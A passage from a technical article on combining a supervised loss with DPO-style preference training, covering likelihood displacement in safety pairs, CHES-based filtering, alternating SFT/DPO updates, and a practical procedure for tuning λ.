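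The 1.8-point gain is small compared with the benchmark's sampling error, and they chose λ by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which biases the comparison towards the version with the term. Changing the reference margin, as their HyPO method does, helped more. If the code averages over tokens, λ = 0.03 adds only about 2% to DPO's initial weight on the chosen tokens of a 300-token answer. That is probably too little to stop displacement, so the result mainly shows that a supervised term with a very small weight does little harm. They searched λ only up to 0.5 because they wanted the supervised loss to support the preference loss without dominating it.

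Wang and colleagues' poor results with a single combined objective, described earlier, are also evidence against using the supervised term for general chat. The term makes even less sense with delta learning pairs, because it would train the model to imitate chosen answers that may be no better than its own.

### Filtering pairs instead of adding the term

Displacement was most harmful when Razin and colleagues tried to make chat models safer. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset, sampled two answers to each from the model, and marked refusals as better than answers that complied. DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on test prompts.

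The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. A reward model picked the better refusal. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of others.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues use the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal state vectors over the positions of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

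$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, but computing it takes only one forward pass over the data. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, and ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring sets made the chosen answers more likely. Pal and colleagues had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that count did not identify the harmful pairs.

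The score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so they filtered with a length-normalised version and kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores. Both this filter and a supervised term on the full data prevented the drop in refusals, but the filter raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Pairs made from a more varied set of answers with human labels caused no displacement even without a filter.

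The toy example with one number per token suggests why removing a pair can work better than adding the supervised term. At the start, with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the state towards "Yes" with a strength of 0.05, and the supervised term pushes it back with a strength of 0.15λ. At λ = 0.33 the two cancel, so the model keeps outputting "No" but learns nothing from the pair. A real model can move in many more directions, so the two need not cancel completely, but they still oppose each other.

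Dropping 85–95% of the pairs is reasonable when most of them compare near-identical refusals. Doing the same to a general chat dataset would lose much more useful data, and the experiment doesn't show that the filter would improve chat scores. A simple first step in safety training is to keep only pairs with one refusal and one answer that complies, since these pairs usually had lower scores.

### Alternating SFT and DPO updates

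The combined losses described so far apply the supervised term to the chosen answers. A developer may instead want to keep skills from a separate SFT dataset during preference training. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that running the two stages one after the other is a poor way to do this, because each stage trains on only one of the two losses.

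For some datasets, sequential training provably stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses, however long each stage runs. When the two losses have different best model parameters, the last stage keeps moving the model towards the optimum for its own loss, and more steps undo more of the earlier training.

The proof covers a simplified model with fixed features and a softmax over answers. It shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are typical. It also puts DPO before SFT, as when fine-tuning an already aligned model on new examples. DPO usually comes last and uses a low learning rate, so the theorem doesn't show how much a model forgets during an ordinary SFT-then-DPO run.

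At each update, their first method, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step on preference pairs with probability λ and otherwise takes an SFT step on the supervised data. On average, this follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses. In the simplified model, they prove that the distance from the best trade-off shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

At each step, the second method, MAXRIGHT, trains on the loss that is further from its own best value. Suppose the DPO loss is 0.50 and could reach 0.30, while the SFT loss is 1.30 and could reach 1.20. With equal weights, the next step is a DPO step, because its gap of 0.20 is larger than the SFT gap of 0.10. The two best values come from separate training runs, which take extra compute. Computing both losses at every step also takes a lot of compute, so the practical version does it only every $k$ steps and uses stored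 values in between. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, training stayed close to the intended balance with $k$ = 1 but swung back and forth between the two losses with $k$ = 1,000.

Fernando and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using pairs from HH-RLHF and supervised examples written by GPT-4. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the HH-RLHF test data. "Mix" adds the two losses together in every step.

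| | Win rate, mostly SFT | Win rate, equal | Win rate, mostly DPO | MMLU, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Mix | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4–74.2% |

Every joint method had a win rate at least 18 points higher than sequential training at the same setting. Most of this gain came from training on both losses together, since the plain mix averaged 84.8%, against 87.1% for ALRIGHT and 85.5% for MAXRIGHT. The MMLU gains were small and less consistent than the paper claims, as each new method scored below sequential training in one of the three settings.

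The main advantage of alternating over mixing two datasets in each step is shorter training time. Mixing took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while alternating added little time. Alternating doesn't have this advantage over a supervised term on the chosen answers, because DPO already does the computation that term needs.

The results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who also alternated between SFT and DPO but found that each SFT stage undid the previous DPO gains. They switched after long blocks of training, whereas ALRIGHT can switch after a single step, so training on one loss doesn't last long enough to erase the effect of the other. The studies also compared their models with different opponents, and win rates above 80% against the HH-RLHF answers don't show that the same recipe would do well against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

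### Using supervised examples as preference data

A related approach adds supervised examples to preference training by treating each one as a winner or loser rather than simply imitating it. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) scores each example with SimPO's average log-probability, then compares the score with the threshold that best separates chosen from rejected answers in a small set of pairs. An example above the threshold counts as a winner over an imaginary answer at the threshold, and one below it counts as a loser. Training starts with all the weight on the real pairs and gradually shifts that weight to the supervised examples.

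Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained with the new method on 611 UltraFeedback pairs and about 21,000 UltraChat conversations, reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The best competing method scored 18.2% with the same number of pairs. For Llama-3-8B, the two were about equal with 611 pairs, but the new method was ahead with ten times as many. The baselines don't include the natural control, SimPO with an ordinary supervised term on the same conversations, so the gain for Mistral may come from the additional data as much as from the labelling method.

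### When to add the term and how to sweep λ

The case for keeping the supervised term is strongest when the chosen answers are correct and the rejected ones differ by only a few tokens, as in mathematics, code or strict output formats. The term is also reasonable when training a base model in one stage, because something has to teach the model the answer format. It is harder to justify for open-ended chat after a full SFT stage, and it is best left out when the chosen answers are weak.

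Before adding it, look at a few dozen prompts on which the chosen answer has lost the most probability, and read new samples from the model. If the new answers are as good as the chosen ones, the decline needs no fix. If they are worse, try removing near-duplicate pairs and lowering the learning rate, since both may solve the problem at less cost to the chat score. If it remains, test the term as follows:

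1. Find out whether the code sums or averages over tokens. Log the supervised and preference losses separately on the first batch. A supervised loss of about 1 or 2 usually means an average, while one in the hundreds means a sum. Also check whether it averages within each answer or over all tokens in the batch, because the second method gives long answers more weight.

2. Compare the weights on a chosen token. DPO starts at β/2. The supervised term adds λ if the code sums, or λ divided by the answer's length if it averages. For SimPO with an averaged term, the lengths cancel, so compare λ directly with β times the pair's gradient weight. At β = 2 and γ = 1, that product is about 1.5 for a pair with equal scores.

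3. Sweep λ on a logarithmic scale. For DPO with an averaged term, 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 are sensible first values. If the best is at the end of the range, extend it. With a summed term, divide these values by the typical length of a chosen answer. For ORPO, remember that a larger λ weakens the supervised part.

4. Include two controls, one with λ = 0 and a lower learning rate, and one with further SFT on the chosen answers alone. If the second does as well as the combined loss, the rejected answers are adding little.

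5. Track the chosen answers' log-probability on held-out pairs, a chat win rate and at least one test with checkable answers. Choose the smallest λ that fixes the observed problem, using development prompts, and repeat that run and the λ = 0 run with new seeds. The held-out log-probability alone is a poor guide, because a large enough λ will always raise it by turning preference training back into SFT.
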